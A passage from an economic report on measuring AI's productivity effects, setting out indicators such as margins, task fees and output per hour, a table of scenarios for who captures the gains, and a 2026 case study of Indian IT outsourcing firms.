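| Physical output per hour | Firms' own records, few official series | Soon inside firms, slowly in public data | Changes in the difficulty of the work |
| Gap between leading and lagging firms | Census records, mostly of factories | Early, but published years later | Price differences between firms |
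| Entry and exit | Business registrations and closures | Months to a few years | Interest rates, new firms that never trade |
| Customers' costs | Buyers' accounts and budgets | After suppliers cut their prices | Buyers using more of a cheaper service |
| AI use | Business surveys, AI bills | Weeks | Light use counted the same as heavy use |

The fee for a fixed task is often the clearest evidence in services, where many firms bill by the hour. Suppose an outsourcing company needs 100 hours for a job, charges $50 an hour and pays its staff $40. AI reduces the job to 60 hours. The customer's bill falls from $5,000 to $3,000, but the company's hourly rate, revenue per hour and 20% margin stay the same. An index of hourly rates would show no change. The customer saves $2,000, which is more than the company's $1,600 saving in wages, because the customer also stops paying the company's $400 profit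 on the 40 hours no longer needed.

If the company is doing the job for a fixed $5,000, it keeps the saving and its margin rises to 52%. When the contract ends, matching a competitor's offer of $3,000 will bring the margin back to 20%. A high margin early in a fixed contract therefore shows that AI has saved work, but not that the company will keep the saving.

Sales volume is a useful indicator of AI spreading only where customers buy more when prices fall. Households will not file more tax returns if the price halves, but companies might translate documents they used to leave in English if translation becomes cheaper. A fall in price can therefore be a sign of AI spreading even if volume does not rise.

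Physical output per hour is the most direct evidence, provided it includes the work AI does. Suppose a call centre answers 50 easy calls a day at 4 minutes each and 50 hard ones at 12 minutes, using 800 minutes of staff time. AI then takes over the easy calls. Staff now answer 5 calls an hour instead of 7.5, because only the hard ones are left. But the centre still answers 100 calls, now with 600 minutes of staff time, so its output per staff hour has risen from 7.5 calls to 10.

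The productivity gap between the best firms and the rest can widen before an industry's average moves much. If one of ten similar firms adopts AI and its workers produce 25% more, the industry's average rises by only 2.5%, while the gap between the adopter and the others rises to 25%. The gap narrows again when rivals catch up, so a narrow gap could mean that nobody uses AI or that everybody does. If productivity is measured by revenue, the gap can also stay at zero throughout because the adopter cuts its price.

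Firm entry and exit matter because a technology can raise productivity by moving customers between firms, as new stores did in American retailing. AI's effect on entry and exit is hard to predict, though, because AI could lower or raise the fixed costs of competing.

Customers' costs are the best check on whether a supplier's price cut is real. For example, an insurer's legal bill per lawsuit is more useful than its total, which might rise because cheaper lawyers let it fight more cases.

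Data on AI use are the quickest evidence to collect and the easiest to overinterpret. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said in a speech that 77% of the bank's staff use an approved AI tool (St. Louis Fed, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*). That figure does not measure how much of their work the tools do. He also cited research by the bank's economists that found higher productivity in occupations where AI use had become more common. Executives' remarks are even less useful. Ozkan and his colleagues examined about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls from 2000 to 2025 and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity concerned gains that the executives expected in the future (Lichtenberg).

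Comparing AI use with productivity across industries gives a better test, and its results so far are modest. In a Kansas City Fed analysis, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that industries with higher AI use had faster growth in output per hour. But a small group of industries accounted for most of the national acceleration, and AI use explained little of the change in industries' contributions to it. Output per hour in the information industry, which includes software and data processing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Many AI sellers are in this industry, so its growth may partly reflect demand for AI itself.

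### What each situation predicts

The next table shows these indicators for each of the four situations from the start of the report. Its entries apply if AI sellers charge by use. If sellers charge a large fixed fee instead, adopters' prices and margins can both fall.

| Indicator | AI weak or hardly used | Customers gain | Adopters keep the gain | AI sellers keep the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
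| Adopters' margins | Flat | Flat | Rise | Flat |
| Price relative to input prices | No change | Falls | No change | No change |
| Fee for a fixed task | No change | Falls | No change | No change |
| Volume or quality | No change | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Physical output per hour | No change | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Gap between firms | No change | Widens, then narrows | Widens and may stay wide | Widens, then narrows |
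| Entry and exit | No change | More of both | Little entry | Little change |
| Customers' costs | No change | Fall | No change | No change |
| AI use | Low | High | High | High |
| AI fees compared with the labour saved | Small | Small | Small | Nearly equal |

Flat margins, no fall in relative prices, no rise in volume or quality, and low use of AI would together suggest that AI is weak or hardly used in an industry. Flat margins fit three of the four situations, so they are not enough on their own. If relative prices have not fallen, customers probably have not gained from lower prices, but they could still have received a better service. Low use makes it unlikely that workers or AI sellers took the gain.

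If AI use is high but margins, prices and quality have not changed, the deciding indicator is physical output per hour. If it has risen, the gain has gone to AI sellers or to workers, and pay and AI bills will show which. If it has not risen, the firms may still be reorganising, as in the J-curve, or they may have bought AI that does not work. These two can only be told apart over time. A firm that has used AI heavily for four years and produces no more per hour than a similar firm without it is much better evidence of weak technology than a firm that never tried it.

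The table covers only AI that firms use to produce something for sale. Households that use chatbots directly may gain without any firm changing a price. The main evidence for those gains is still surveys of how much money people would accept to give up chatbots.

### IT outsourcing in 2026

Indian IT companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys write and maintain software for clients worldwide. The industry is a good test because current AI can do much of its work, its contracts come up for renewal, and its largest companies publish their margins every quarter.

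*India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS had an operating margin of 24% in July–September 2026, unchanged from the previous quarter, and that Infosys held its margin at 21%. An investor looking only at these margins could conclude that AI had no effect.

Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to reduce the Indian IT industry's revenue by 3% to 4% in the fiscal year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Clients are demanding steep price cuts, and the largest companies increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours worked (Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026)). Infosys cut its revenue growth forecast for the year from 1.5%–3% to 1%–2%, partly because clients wanted a share of the productivity savings, as EconoTimes'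 *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026) reports.

The identity gives a rough estimate of the productivity growth these figures imply. If a company with a 21% margin lowers its prices by 3.5% while its wages and other input prices rise by 5%, it must do about 9% more work with the same inputs to keep its margin. The 5% is an assumption, and Nomura's figure is a forecast of lost revenue, not a price index. The calculation also ignores exchange rates, which matter here.

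Indian IT companies earn mostly foreign currency and pay many of their staff in rupees, so a weaker rupee raises their margins without any change in how they work. Free Press Journal's *IT Sector Faces Muted Q2 Results* (2026) forecast that a weaker rupee would give margins some relief. If each dollar bought 5% more rupees, and the company in the example earned only dollars and paid only rupees, it would need productivity growth of less than 4% to hold its margin. That is still a gain, but it is less than half the original estimate.

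Weak demand could also explain some of the price cuts. *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) attributed slow growth in April–June to both AI and the conflict in the Middle East. The typical large company's revenue grew by only about 0.35% from the previous quarter. Price cuts caused only by weak demand would normally reduce margins, as in the price war in the first table. Margins held up, but the rupee's exchange rate makes it hard to tell how much of that was due to AI.

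| Indicator | Evidence in 2026 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | Flat at TCS and Infosys | Adopters are not keeping a large gain |
| Fees and relative prices | Nomura expects cuts worth 3% to 4% of revenue | Customers are gaining |
| Volume of work | Soft at Infosys, though its AI revenue rose 29% in a quarter | Unclear |
| Physical output per hour | No public count | Unknown |
| AI use | High enough for clients to demand a share of the savings | AI is not idle |
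| Customers' costs | Lower bills for the same work | Customers are gaining |

The evidence best fits customers gaining from AI. If AI were hardly used, clients would have little reason to expect productivity savings, and if AI sellers were taking all the savings, outsourcing companies could not cut prices and hold their margins for long. Volume fits this explanation least well. A company whose revenue grows by 1.5% while its prices fall by 3.5% must be doing about 5% more work, which does not fit well with Infosys's complaint about soft volumes. Infosys's prices may have fallen by less than the industry's, or new kinds of work may have replaced some of the old.

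Most clients would not notice the gain in their accounts. A retailer that spends 2% of its revenue on outsourced IT saves 0.07% of revenue when the price falls by 3.5%. If it kept all the savings, a 10% margin would rise to 10.07%.

Forecasters disagree about how long the price cuts will last. Nomura thinks the pressure could begin to ease within two to three quarters. According to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026), the brokerage Systematix thinks AI could lower fees for older kinds of work further before sales of AI projects make up the difference. If Nomura is right, an analyst who compares 2028 with 2027 may find prices and margins steady, although clients still pay less than in 2025. The comparison should therefore use a baseline from before the price cuts.
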